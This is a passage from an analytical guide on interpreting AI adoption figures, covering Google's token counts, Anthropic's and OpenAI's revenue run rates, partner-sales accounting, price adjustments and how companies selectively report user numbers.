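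The same problem affects the sevenfold annual growth that Google announced in May 2026, because that year includes the doubling between May and July 2025. From July 2025 to May 2026, the total grew at an annualized rate of about 4.1×. A forecaster extending the series from May 2026 should have started with an annual growth rate closer to 4× than 7×.

### Where Google's tokens come from

Google separately reports tokens that pass through its application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software call its models. In May 2026 the APIs handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 0.82 quadrillion in a 30-day month, which was 26% of the total. In October 2025 they handled 7 billion a minute, which was 23% of the total.

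That leaves about 2.4 quadrillion tokens a month from elsewhere. If the total includes use by Google's own staff, they account for a little of this. Pichai said Google's internal developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day, or about 90 trillion a month, which is 3% of the total.

The Gemini app's share is harder to estimate, but the slowdown limits how large it can be. Pichai reported that queries in the app tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025. Google's monthly total rose by 320 trillion tokens over roughly the same period. If tokens per query stayed the same and no other product's token use fell, the app used at most 160 trillion tokens in July, since tripling that would account for the entire increase. In October, it would have used at most 480 trillion. Subtracting that and the APIs' 300 trillion from the total leaves at least 520 trillion, or 40%,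 for everything else.

Search is the obvious candidate for much of that remainder. To write an AI summary, the model may have to read several web pages, so even a short answer can use thousands of tokens. If each of the 2.5 billion people who see AI Overviews got three a day at 5,000 tokens each, the summaries would use about 1.1 quadrillion tokens a month. The daily count and the tokens per summary are guesses, but they show that a feature people see without asking for it could plausibly account for a third of Google's total in May 2026.

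The API series is therefore the better signal of deliberate use, and more current. API volume rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to more than 10 billion at the next results, 16 billion in April 2026 and 22 billion in July. Rijo reports nearly 32 billion for October 2026, or about 1.4 quadrillion a month. Google's APIs alone now process more tokens than all of Google's products did a year earlier.

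Google's wording has varied slightly. In April, Pichai (2026) attributed the tokens to "direct API use by our customers" in *Q1 2026 earnings call*. In May and July he referred only to "our model APIs". The later wording may just be shorthand, but it could also include calls from Google's own software.

### Users, requests and tokens per request

Google has published enough about the Gemini app to estimate users and requests per user, two of the three factors behind total tokens. In the year to May 2026, monthly users rose 2.25-fold, from 400 million to 900 million, and daily requests rose more than sevenfold. Requests per monthly user therefore roughly tripled.

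Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, added that the app's daily users had tripled in a year. That year ended two months later, so the figures don't match exactly, but together they give a rough breakdown:

7 (requests) ≈ 2.25 (monthly users) × 1.3 (days of use per user) × 2.3 (requests per day of use)

On a logarithmic scale, new users accounted for about 42% of the growth in requests. The rest came from people using the app on more days and making more requests per day of use. This is good evidence of growing depth that doesn't depend on token counts.

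Turning token counts into a measure of use also requires knowing the number of tokens per request. The best-known estimate comes from when Google added reasoning to its Flash models, the cheaper and faster part of the Gemini range. The Decoder's *Gemini Flash 2.5 becomes 150 times more expensive for reasoning tasks* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 times as many tokens as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

That figure comes from tests by Artificial Analysis, whose questions are much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. Ordinary use would also include many requests without reasoning, so it would be a mistake to multiply or divide Google's whole total by 17. If a share *r* of requests used 17 times as many tokens and the rest didn't change, average tokens per request would be 1 + 16*r* times as high. With reasoning on a tenth of requests, the average would be 2.6 times as high, and with reasoning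 on half of them, nine times.

According to The Decoder, reasoning models were probably the main reason for Google's token growth in 2025. The timing fits, since switching on reasoning raises tokens per request once and growth then falls back, which is roughly what happened between May and October. But Google was also expanding AI search over those months, and its token totals don't show how much each contributed.

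By 2026, agents were increasing the number of tokens per task in a different way. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash generated 73 million tokens, almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash's 72 million, but it used far more input tokens, mainly because it took more turns in the agent tests. The full set of tests cost 5.5 times as much to run as it had for Gemini 3 Flash. Google had tripled the price per token, and the remaining increase of about 1.8 times came from higher token use.

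Agents also make "request" ambiguous. A person who asks an agent to book a trip has made one request, but the company supplying the model may receive 20. For agents, counting tasks is safer than counting calls to the model.

Product decisions can lower tokens per request. Rijo reports that free Gemini accounts lost access to Flash and Pro on 9 October 2026, leaving only Flash-Lite, Google's lightest model. If Flash-Lite writes less reasoning, free users' token counts could fall even if they ask as many questions as before.

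### Real use or computing effort?

Pichai calls tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of adoption and says many of them represent "a problem being solved". The case is strongest for outside customers, because a company that pays by the token has a reason not to waste them. In October 2025, nearly 150 Google Cloud customers had each processed about a trillion tokens over the previous year. By July 2026, nearly 500 had passed a trillion. Google said that month that it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand, so its totals may understate how much customers wanted to use.

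A longer process can also mean better work. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored far higher than Gemini 3 Flash (1,656 points against 1,204) on a test of realistic office tasks. An agent that reads a contract five times and catches an error has arguably done more for its user than a chatbot that skims it once.

The Decoder argues that the total mainly measures computing load. A reasoning model may go through dozens of steps to answer "Hi" without giving the user anything extra. The count of trillion-token customers has the same weakness. A firm that used 300 billion tokens a year would pass a trillion if its software started using four times as many tokens per task, even if the same staff did the same work.

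Both arguments are partly right, but about different tokens. Growth in paid API traffic is hard to explain unless customers find the models more useful, even if it exaggerates how much more they do with them. Google's combined total is much weaker evidence because Google controls how many summaries appear, as Evans pointed out, and also chooses which model writes them.

Neither measure shows much about how many businesses use AI. Pichai said in May that top companies were each processing about a trillion tokens a day. At that rate, one company uses about 30 trillion a month, roughly three times what all of Google's products used in May 2024. In April 2026, 35 of the 330 customers that had used more than a trillion tokens had passed 10 trillion. Those 35 together used at least 350 trillion, so a few dozen firms can move the total while the share of businesses using AI stays the same.

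### When employers rank staff by tokens

In 2026, some technology companies ranked employees on leaderboards by how many tokens they used, to encourage them to try AI. The leaderboards also gave employees a reason to use more tokens than their work required. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it.

An employee can easily raise their token count by choosing the longest reasoning setting, attaching a whole archive when one page would do, or leaving several agents running overnight. Suppose two programmers fix the same bug. One gives the model the faulty file and uses 50,000 tokens. The other has an agent reread the entire program 100 times, at 200,000 tokens each time, and uses 20 million. The second programmer ranks far higher by token count, though both achieved the same result.

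This kind of waste is hard to detect from outside because it looks like deep adoption. The tokens come from real employees using ordinary work accounts, and they are often paid for, so even a filter for paid traffic would keep them.

Rapid growth in a company's token use doesn't prove that employees are gaming the metric, though. Google's internal developer tools went from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than 3 trillion in May. Its workforce can't have grown sixfold in two months, so nearly all of the increase must have come from more tokens per employee. Pichai said the tools had dramatically sped up Google's work, and in July he gave the example of a Chrome team on course to finish a two-year project in three months. We can't tell from one successful project how many of the 3 trillion daily tokens were useful, but completed projects are better evidence of usefulness than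 additional token counts.

Leaderboards could also lead to a later fall in token counts. Pichai said in May that many companies were already using up their annual token budgets. If their finance departments respond by cutting waste, token counts could drop even though every employee who relied on AI still does. A forecaster who had read the earlier rise as adoption might then mistake the drop for people giving up on AI.

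### Token data from other companies

OpenAI's traffic had reached 15 billion tokens a minute by spring 2026, according to a blog post by Ifrah, and Google's APIs were handling 16 billion in April. If OpenAI's figure covers only its API, as Google's does, it leaves out ChatGPT. The two figures would then be a fair comparison of the companies' API business, but they wouldn't show whose models people use more overall.

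Comparisons can also go wrong when the writer mistakes the period a figure covers. Tunguz compared 250 Microsoft customers, each on course to use more than a trillion tokens a year, with nearly 350 Google customers that had each used more than 100 billion, and concluded that Microsoft's threshold was ten times as high. But Pichai (2026), in *Q4 earnings call*, said that Google's customers had used their 100 billion "in December alone". That is a pace of 1.2 trillion a year, so the thresholds are nearly the same. Tunguz also gives 430 trillion as the annual equivalent of Google's 10 billion tokens a minute, but that is the monthly figure.

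OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to many companies' models, has published much more detail than the AI companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. By October 2025, Google was processing that many every two or three days.

The study is useful to a forecaster mainly because it breaks down the token total. Average input per request grew roughly fourfold, according to a summary by Buteau. Empirical Economics of AI, a collection of research summaries, reports that programming requests averaged more than 20,000 tokens of input and that reasoning models handled over half of all tokens by late 2025. The first widely used reasoning model had come out only in December 2024.

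Token shares overstate the popularity of whatever uses the most tokens per request. For example, if a request to a reasoning model uses four times as many tokens as a request to any other model, reasoning models could account for half of all tokens with only a fifth of the requests.

OpenRouter's users aren't typical either. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter has more than 5 million developers, with access to over 300 models. The service suits people who like to compare and switch models. Its data leave out chatbot subscriptions, AI built into office software, and large firms' direct purchases from Google or OpenAI. The data are therefore better for learning how tokens per request change than for estimating how much AI the world uses.

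Prompt counts don't rise when requests use more tokens, because a prompt counts once however long the model works on it. Rijo cites estimates from the research firm Comscore that Gemini's share of US prompts across seven assistants rose from 17% to 30% between January and June 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore didn't disclose its panel sizes or margins of error. Shares also don't show whether the total number of prompts grew, but they would be a useful check if a company claimed that it had begun to process more tokens than a rival.

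### From tokens to tasks

A token series becomes more useful after four steps. Here they are applied to Google's figures for the year to October 2026.

1. **Keep only paid traffic from outside customers.** For Google, the closest series is API use, which excludes search summaries and the free Gemini app. It grew from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 4.6-fold. Some API traffic may still be free or internal.
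2. **Separate the products.** Coding, chat and search use very different numbers of tokens. Suppose programming requests use 20,000 tokens each and all others use 2,000. If programming rises from 10% to 20% of requests, average tokens per request go up by 47% with no increase in the number of requests. Google doesn't publish this split for its API, so the estimate has to carry the uncertainty forward.
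3. **Divide by the change in tokens per task.** The Artificial Analysis tests suggest a factor of about 1.8 between two Flash models. Dividing 4.6 by 1.8 gives growth of about 2.5-fold in tasks. To use the cost of running a test in this way, a forecaster must first take out any change in price.
4. **Repeat the division with other plausible factors.** If tokens per task didn't change at all, tasks grew 4.6-fold. If they rose fourfold, as OpenRouter's average input did, tasks grew by only about 15%.

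The fourfold rise is probably too high for a single year, because OpenRouter's study covers a longer period and counts only input tokens. The 1.8 figure comes from one pair of models on unusually hard tests, and most customers probably didn't switch models on the day of release. A reasonable estimate is that customers gave Google's models two to three times as much work as a year earlier, but anything from slightly more to 4.6 times as much is possible.

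Even a perfect count of tasks would ignore their size, so an agent that rewrites a program would count the same as one that renames a file. Dividing token counts by tokens per task also removes some real gains in what each task achieves. Some of Google's growth may also have come from customers who moved their work from another supplier, which doesn't increase total AI use. Adding up API traffic from several suppliers would help with that, if they all count cached and reasoning tokens the same way.

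## Reading revenue and annualised run rates

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Its run rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion, judging by Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, which reports a sevenfold rise by the end of July 2026. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026). The run rate at the end of 2025 was therefore about twice that year's revenue and less than a third of the revenue for the following nine months.

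Before using revenue as a signal of adoption, a forecaster has to work out what kind of revenue a headline refers to, whose sales it includes, and how much prices have changed.

### Recognised, recurring and annualised revenue

Recognised revenue is the amount a company records in its accounts as it delivers a service. If someone pays $240 in January for a year's subscription, the company recognises $20 a month. For customers who pay by usage, the timing depends on when they use the service. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) notes that customers' activity affects when Anthropic records revenue from existing arrangements. Recognised revenue is therefore a better sign of use than the value of signed contracts.

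Recurring revenue is the part of revenue that should come in again without a new sale, usually because customers have subscriptions or long contracts. News stories often use the term for any run rate. Mills, for example, calls the same OpenAI figure "annual recurring revenue" in one paragraph and an "annualized revenue run rate" in another.

The difference matters for AI companies because many of their customers pay by usage. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments. Most of Anthropic's run rate is therefore not recurring in the strict sense. Its customers may well keep buying, but they can cut their spending as soon as a cheaper model comes out.

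Anthropic reportedly calculates its run rate in two parts. Willison (2026) quotes the formula from a Reuters Breakingviews column, which relied on one unnamed person:

run rate = usage sales in the last 28 days × 13 + monthly subscriptions × 12

Suppose a company takes in $900 million from usage in 28 days and $150 million a month from subscriptions. Its run rate is $900 million × 13 + $150 million × 12, or $11.7 billion + $1.8 billion = $13.5 billion.

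The 28-day window has two advantages over a calendar month. It always contains four of each weekday, which helps if business customers use AI less at weekends. Its length is also fixed, whereas months vary. If daily sales stayed the same, multiplying February's sales by 12 would give $10.8 billion and multiplying March's would give $12.0 billion, an apparent rise of 11% in the run rate.

A run rate assumes that sales will stay where they are, so it can't forecast revenue for a fast-growing company, whichever window is used to calculate it. For example, a company that sold $1 billion of AI last month and has been growing by 10% a month has a run rate of $12 billion. Its revenue over the past twelve months was about $7.5 billion, and if that growth continued, its revenue over the next twelve would be about $23.5 billion.

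### Checking run rates against later results

Anthropic's filings to sell shares to the public made it possible to check its run rates. A quarter's revenue multiplied by four should be close to the run rate in the middle of that quarter.

| Run rate | Recognised revenue for the quarter | Quarter × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $47 billion, May 2026 | $11.6 billion, April to June | $46.4 billion |
| $65 billion, end of July 2026 | $17.0 billion, July to September | $67.8 billion |

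The quarterly figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The May run rate is within 2% of annualised quarterly revenue, about as close as anyone could expect.

The July figure also matches, but the match implies that growth slowed sharply after July. July is the first month of its quarter, so if sales had kept growing fast, the quarter should have come out well above $65 billion a year. The run rate had been rising by about 18% a month between mid-May and July. At that pace, monthly sales of $5.4 billion in July would have become $6.4 billion in August and $7.6 billion in September, for a total of $19.4 billion. The actual total of $17.0 billion implies growth of only about 4% a month after July.

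A forecaster who extended the run rate in early August would have missed that slowdown, which had several possible causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. If customers were moving to OpenAI, Anthropic's slower growth would be weak evidence about AI adoption as a whole.

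The comparison confirms that Anthropic's run rates reflected sales that continued, not a few unusually good days. It doesn't show whether Anthropic should count sales through partners in full, because both sides of the comparison count them the same way. It also doesn't confirm projections, such as the $100 billion run rate that Reuters sources expected Anthropic to reach by the end of 2026. If September's run rate was about $71 billion, as growth of 4% a month implies, sales would have to grow by about 12% a month for the rest of the year to reach that level.

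Even recognised revenue can change slightly after the first report. On 14 October, Anthropic gave investors a preliminary third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). The amended filing gave a figure of $16.956 billion, still unaudited (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*).

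### A run rate based on one day

In December 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that ChatGPT's advertising business had reached an annualised run rate of $3 billion on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. The run rate had been $2 billion shortly before and $1 billion in August, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

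A run rate of $3 billion is about $8.2 million a day, while $2 billion is about $5.5 million. Cyber Monday therefore brought in roughly $2.7 million more than a normal day. If advertising had returned to normal the next day, the year's revenue would have risen by that amount, not by $1 billion. A 28-day window with one Cyber Monday and 27 normal days would have given a run rate of about $2.04 billion.

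Friar warned the audience, "it is taking a one-day, so I don't want to oversell it." Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, a republished TechCrunch story, includes the warning, but many people will have seen only the number. The doubling from August to the weeks before the holidays is more useful evidence of growth than the one-day jump.

Advertising revenue is also a weak signal of use in the short run. Advertisers compete harder for space before the holidays, so ad prices can rise even if ChatGPT use doesn't change.

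### Counting sales through partners

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon that rents out computing power. The cloud provider and the lab that made the model share the money, and the lab has to decide how much of it to count as revenue. In April 2026 an OpenAI memo disputed Anthropic's revenue figure on this point.

Accountants ask whether a company is the principal in a sale or an agent. A hotel that rents out a room for $200 is the principal and records $200. A travel website that arranges the booking and keeps $30 is an agent and records $30. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor interviewed in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, says the test depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

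Anthropic considers itself the principal in sales through cloud providers, so when a customer pays $100 for Claude this way, it records $100 of revenue and treats the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). McKenna notes that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

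#### How much the method changes Anthropic's figure

KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, reports that partners receive about 16% of the sales made through them, and that such sales were half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Subtracting the partners' cut would lower Anthropic's total by only about 8%. A source who knows Anthropic's finances told Axios the reduction would be 6% to 10%.

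On a run rate of $65 billion, that reduction is $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion. OpenAI's reported run rate was $40 billion at the time, so the cloud providers' cut accounts for only about a fifth of the $25 billion gap between the companies.

But "net" can mean more than one thing. Reuters describes OpenAI as excluding sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which is different from counting them minus a commission. Here are three ways to count the revenue of a hypothetical lab that sells $50 million of AI directly and $50 million through cloud providers that keep 16% of what they sell.

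| What the lab counts | Revenue |
|---|---|
| All sales in full | $100 million |
| All sales, minus the providers' cut | $92 million |
| Direct sales only | $50 million |

Moving from the first method to the second barely changes the total, but moving to the third halves it. When a company reports "net revenue", a forecaster needs to check whether the figure includes partner sales at all.

#### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

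On 29 September 2026 Mills reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the Financial Times put it at almost $50 billion for the same month. Most accounts attribute the gap to an attempt to estimate OpenAI's revenue under Anthropic's method.

*OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) compares conflicting accounts of who made that attempt. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the $70 billion figure to investors, but a source told CNN that the number didn't come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after Friar said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

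The Information's account suggests that the investor mistakenly applied a whole quarter's growth to a figure from the middle of the quarter, multiplying OpenAI's mid-August run rate of $40 billion by 1.7 to get $68 billion. The $40 billion was itself too high by OpenAI's current method, because it reportedly included revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. Nobody has confirmed that the investor made this calculation, and an adjustment for partner sales may also have contributed.

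The first story also reported growth of more than 70% since the start of July, so readers could have spotted a problem that day. Dividing a run rate of $70 billion by 1.7 gives about $41 billion at the start of July. OpenAI's run rate was $40 billion in mid-August, so it would have had no growth until then, followed by 75% growth in six weeks. A run rate of $50 billion gives about $29 billion at the start of July, which fits much better with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or $27 billion a year.

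The same number had a different meaning on 9 October, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Anyone collecting figures from headlines could now record $70 billion as OpenAI's run rate in September, although the actual run rate was only about $50 billion at the end of November.

### What revenue shows about adoption

Usage-based revenue excludes customers who don't use the model, whereas downloads and paid seats can include them. Usage-based sales make up 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so most of that revenue reflects actual use. Subscription revenue is weaker evidence of use.

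Advertising is starting to bring free users into OpenAI's revenue figures, which otherwise leave them out. But advertisers pay for these users' attention, so ad revenue doesn't show how much the users value the chatbot.

Revenue is also concentrated among a few customers. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $8.3 billion, or about $1.7 billion each. Ramp's median paying customer spends $15.70 per employee per month on AI, so a ten-person firm at that level would spend about $1,400 in nine months. Anthropic would need nearly 1.2 million such firms to replace the revenue from one average top-five customer. If that customer moved to a rival, Anthropic's revenue could fall by 5% with no change in how many businesses use AI.

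Some of the largest customers may be software companies that build AI into their own products. In that case, one customer in Anthropic's accounts could represent thousands of firms that use Claude without buying it directly. Concentrated revenue therefore doesn't prove that use is concentrated, and forecasters can't use revenue to count the firms that use AI.

Franzen reports figures that come closer to measuring breadth of use, at least among big spenders. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them at least $10 million. These counts can grow because heavy use is spreading beyond a handful of firms, but, like Google's count of trillion-token customers, they can also grow because the same work takes more tokens.

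Some revenue comes from use that may not last. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. For the first nine months, that would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If Anthropic closes those accounts, its revenue could fall without any drop in demand from legitimate customers.

### Adjusting revenue for falling prices

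Economists often estimate how much more people bought by dividing the growth in spending by the change in prices, which is called deflating. If spending on AI doubles while prices halve, customers are buying four times as much.

The result depends heavily on what counts as the price of AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The decline can be faster on individual tests. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year.

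The prices customers pay can change far more slowly. Anthropic said that price cuts in new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Adding that amount back gives the revenue it would have earned from the same use at the old prices. The table compares this adjustment with Epoch AI's average, which works out to a 1.9-fold decline per quarter.

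| Price measure | Change in price over the quarter | Growth in the quantity of AI sold |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 47% |
| Anthropic's price cuts and discounts | −3% | 52% |
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score | −47% | About 180% |

The last row would be right if customers kept buying the same level of ability and bought more of it as it got cheaper, but many upgrade instead. A law firm that spends $1,000 a month on the best model two years in a row may check the same number of contracts, only more accurately. Deflating its spending by a factor of 13 would make it look as if the firm used 13 times as much AI. The middle row is a better guide to how much customers use because it is based on the prices they paid.

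Token prices can rise, as they did with Gemini 3.5 Flash. An index of token prices would have risen, but an index of the cost of a fixed level of ability might have fallen, because the new model was more capable.

Switching between models causes a different problem. Suppose a strong model costs $10 per million tokens and a simple one costs $1. A customer who uses 50 million tokens of each pays $550. The next year, the customer uses 20 million tokens of the strong model and 180 million of the simple one, and pays $380. Token use has doubled and spending has fallen by 31%, with no change in either price. Adjusting spending with an index of list prices would still show a 31% fall, while adjusting it with the average price per token would show that use had doubled. Which result is better depends on whether the simple model now does work that used to require the strong one.

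Subscriptions need another measure, because the same fee can buy more or less use over time. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it mistakenly deducted too little from most users' allowances when they used the new models. After correcting the error, it told subscribers that they would reach their limits 40% faster on GPT-6.2 Astra. Before the correction, the same fee had bought about 1.4 times as much use of that model.

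A forecaster should therefore split revenue by type before adjusting it for price. Dividing subscription revenue by the average fee gives the number of subscribers, which measures breadth of adoption. Dividing usage sales by the prices of the models customers bought gives the number of tokens, which still has to be adjusted for tokens per task. Dividing advertising revenue by the price per advertisement gives the number of advertisements sold. Applying a single price index to total revenue would mix several unrelated changes and give a number that is hard to interpret.

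### Making two companies' figures comparable

Comparing two companies, or adding them together, takes five steps.

1. **Use the same period.** Recognised revenue for the same quarter is best. If only run rates are available, they should cover similar windows and dates. For a company growing 10% a month, a difference of six weeks changes the run rate by about 15%.
2. **Treat partner sales the same way.** The forecaster can subtract the partners' cut from one company's figure or add it to the other's. For a forecast of use, it makes sense to count sales in full, because a customer who pays $100 for AI uses the same amount however the sellers divide the money.
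3. **Compare the same products.** Advertising should come out of OpenAI's total before a comparison of how much customers pay for AI.
4. **Adjust each type of revenue for its own price changes.** This matters most when comparing growth rates, since one company may have cut its prices more than the other.
5. **Count each customer's payment once.** A sum of several companies' revenue should include only one layer of the supply chain.

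The second step can change which company appears larger. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported $11.6 billion in revenue and OpenAI reported $6.7 billion. Subtracting 8% for the cloud providers' cut lowers Anthropic's figure to about $10.7 billion, still far above OpenAI's. But Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If that share also held in the second quarter, Anthropic's direct sales were about $6 billion, slightly below OpenAI's total. OpenAI's direct sales may also be a little below $6.7 billion, because its total could include its share of some partner sales. The two companies may therefore have sold similar amounts directly to customers, even though Anthropic's reported revenue was more than 70% higher.

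Double counting is the main danger in the fifth step. Suppose a hospital pays $100 for software that summarises medical notes. The software company spends $60 of that on Claude through a cloud provider, which keeps 16% and passes on $50.40 to Anthropic. The software company records $100 of revenue, and Anthropic records the full $60. If the cloud provider also records the full $60, the three companies report a total of $220 of AI revenue, although the hospital spent only $100.

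To avoid this, a forecaster can add up either what final customers spend or what the labs take in. Final customers' spending tracks adoption more closely, because it includes firms that buy AI inside other software, but it is harder to measure, since the hospital's $100 pays for the software company's own work as well as for AI. Figures for the labs' revenue are easier to collect, and a total based on them should leave out cloud providers' sales of the same models and the revenue of software companies that resell them.

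## Allowing for what companies choose to report

In January 2026 OpenAI published its annualised revenue for the past three years but not its number of users. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, wrote only that weekly and daily users "continue to produce all-time highs". That would be true whether growth was fast or had nearly stopped, because a growing product sets a new high with each user it gains. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which may be why Friar left the number out.

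Companies measure far more than they publish. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists the evidence behind the company's investment decisions, including workload growth, enterprise commitments and how fully it uses its computing capacity. OpenAI seldom publishes figures for any of these. A forecaster has to allow for this selective reporting without assuming that every unpublished figure is bad.

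### What five companies publish

| Company | Main figures since 2024 | Usual occasion | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT weekly users: 200 million (Aug 2024), 800 million (Oct 2025), more than 1.2 billion (Dec 2026) | Funding rounds, developer events, product announcements | Daily and monthly users, retention |
| Anthropic | Run rate: over $5 billion (Aug 2025), $47 billion (May 2026), $65 billion (July 2026) | Funding rounds, press reports and, since October 2026, share-sale filings | How many people use Claude |
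| Google | Monthly tokens: 480 trillion (May 2025), 3,200 trillion (May 2026). Gemini monthly users: 400 million (May 2025), 1 billion (Oct 2026) | Earnings calls, annual developer conference | Weekly users, tokens for each product |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot seats: 15 million (Jan 2026), 20 million (Apr 2026), 30 million (July 2026) | Earnings calls | Share of seats in use |
| Meta | Meta AI monthly users: 700 million (Jan 2025), 1 billion (May 2025) | Earnings calls, shareholder meeting | How many people meant to use it |

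Companies tend to favour measures on which they do well. Anthropic earns more than OpenAI but has far fewer users, so revenue suits it better than a user count would. That may be why it favours revenue, but a simpler explanation is that it sells mainly to businesses, and such a company would track revenue anyway.

The choice of measure can change how large a lead looks. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, presumably Gemini. A month earlier, Fortune reported that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and Gemini had more than 750 million monthly users. ChatGPT's lead in users was therefore much smaller than its lead in visits. Both comparisons can be accurate, because visits also depend on how often each person returns.

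Companies sometimes switch to a less flattering number. In 2025 Microsoft reported monthly users across all its Copilots, a figure that reached 150 million in October. Three months later it reported 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot alone, which is much easier to interpret.

### How selection shapes the numbers

#### Publishing at milestones

OpenAI tends to publish user counts when it has something else to announce. It reported 500 million weekly users on 31 March 2025, the day it announced a $40 billion funding round. It reported 900 million in late February 2026. According to the marketing blog mr-branding (2026), it also announced $110 billion in new investment then. When OpenAI closed that round at $122 billion a month later, it still reported "more than 900 million".

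A company is more likely to raise money and publicise its numbers when business is going well, so its published figures may come disproportionately from good periods. Reporting in round numbers also distorts the picture, because steady growth looks like months of no change followed by a jump of 100 million.

#### Changing the wording

In a post on 31 July 2026, Friar claimed more than a billion "active users" but didn't specify a period. If Friar meant monthly users, the claim could already have been true for two months, according to the outside estimate in Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*.

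Two weeks later, in a post about a new chief revenue officer, OpenAI (2026) reported over a billion weekly active users and over two million business customers. Both figures appeared in a single sentence that ended "twice as many as a year ago". The doubling can only refer to business customers, because ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users a year earlier.

OpenAI's count of developers changed more fundamentally. In *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, Willison (2025) contrasts the 2 million weekly developers that OpenAI claimed in 2023 with the 4 million developers it claimed in 2025. OpenAI's event page (2025) describes the 4 million as developers who "have built with OpenAI". A count of everyone who has ever built something can't fall when developers leave, as a weekly count can, so the two figures don't show whether the number of weekly developers went up or down.

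OpenAI may also have changed how it counts businesses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Marks 1 Million Business Customer Milestone* quotes OpenAI's original definition, which covered organisations that "actively pay OpenAI for business use". In September 2026, OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reported that the company's products "reach" 2.5 million businesses. OpenAI may still count only paying organisations, but a forecaster shouldn't assume so.

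#### Widening what counts

OpenAI also changed what it said its billion users were using. It referred to "our models" on 31 July, "our products" on 13 August, and ChatGPT itself on 31 August. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) then announced "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could cover more than ChatGPT. OpenAI may have counted the same thing each time, and anyone calculating growth from these statements has to assume it did.

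A company can start counting more people as users without changing the wording of its announcements. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use. OpenAI identified logged-in users by their accounts and logged-out users by cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. Someone who used ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop without logging in would count twice. It is unclear when OpenAI began to include logged-out users in its public totals. If it added them between two announcements, some of the reported growth came from the new definition.

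#### Describing only those who stayed

In the July post Friar also wrote that, six months after signing up, people send roughly 50% more messages a day. She didn't say whether this average includes people who had stopped using ChatGPT. Suppose 100 people join and each send four messages a day, and six months later 40 remain and each send six. Messages per remaining user have risen by 50%, but the group's daily total has fallen from 400 to 240. The claim is good evidence that people who keep using ChatGPT send more messages over time, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how many newcomers stay.

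#### Switching when growth slows

Google published monthly token totals in May, July and October 2025, and the October total showed that growth had slowed sharply. Google did not publish another monthly total until May 2026. In the meantime, it reported the number of tokens its APIs handled per minute.

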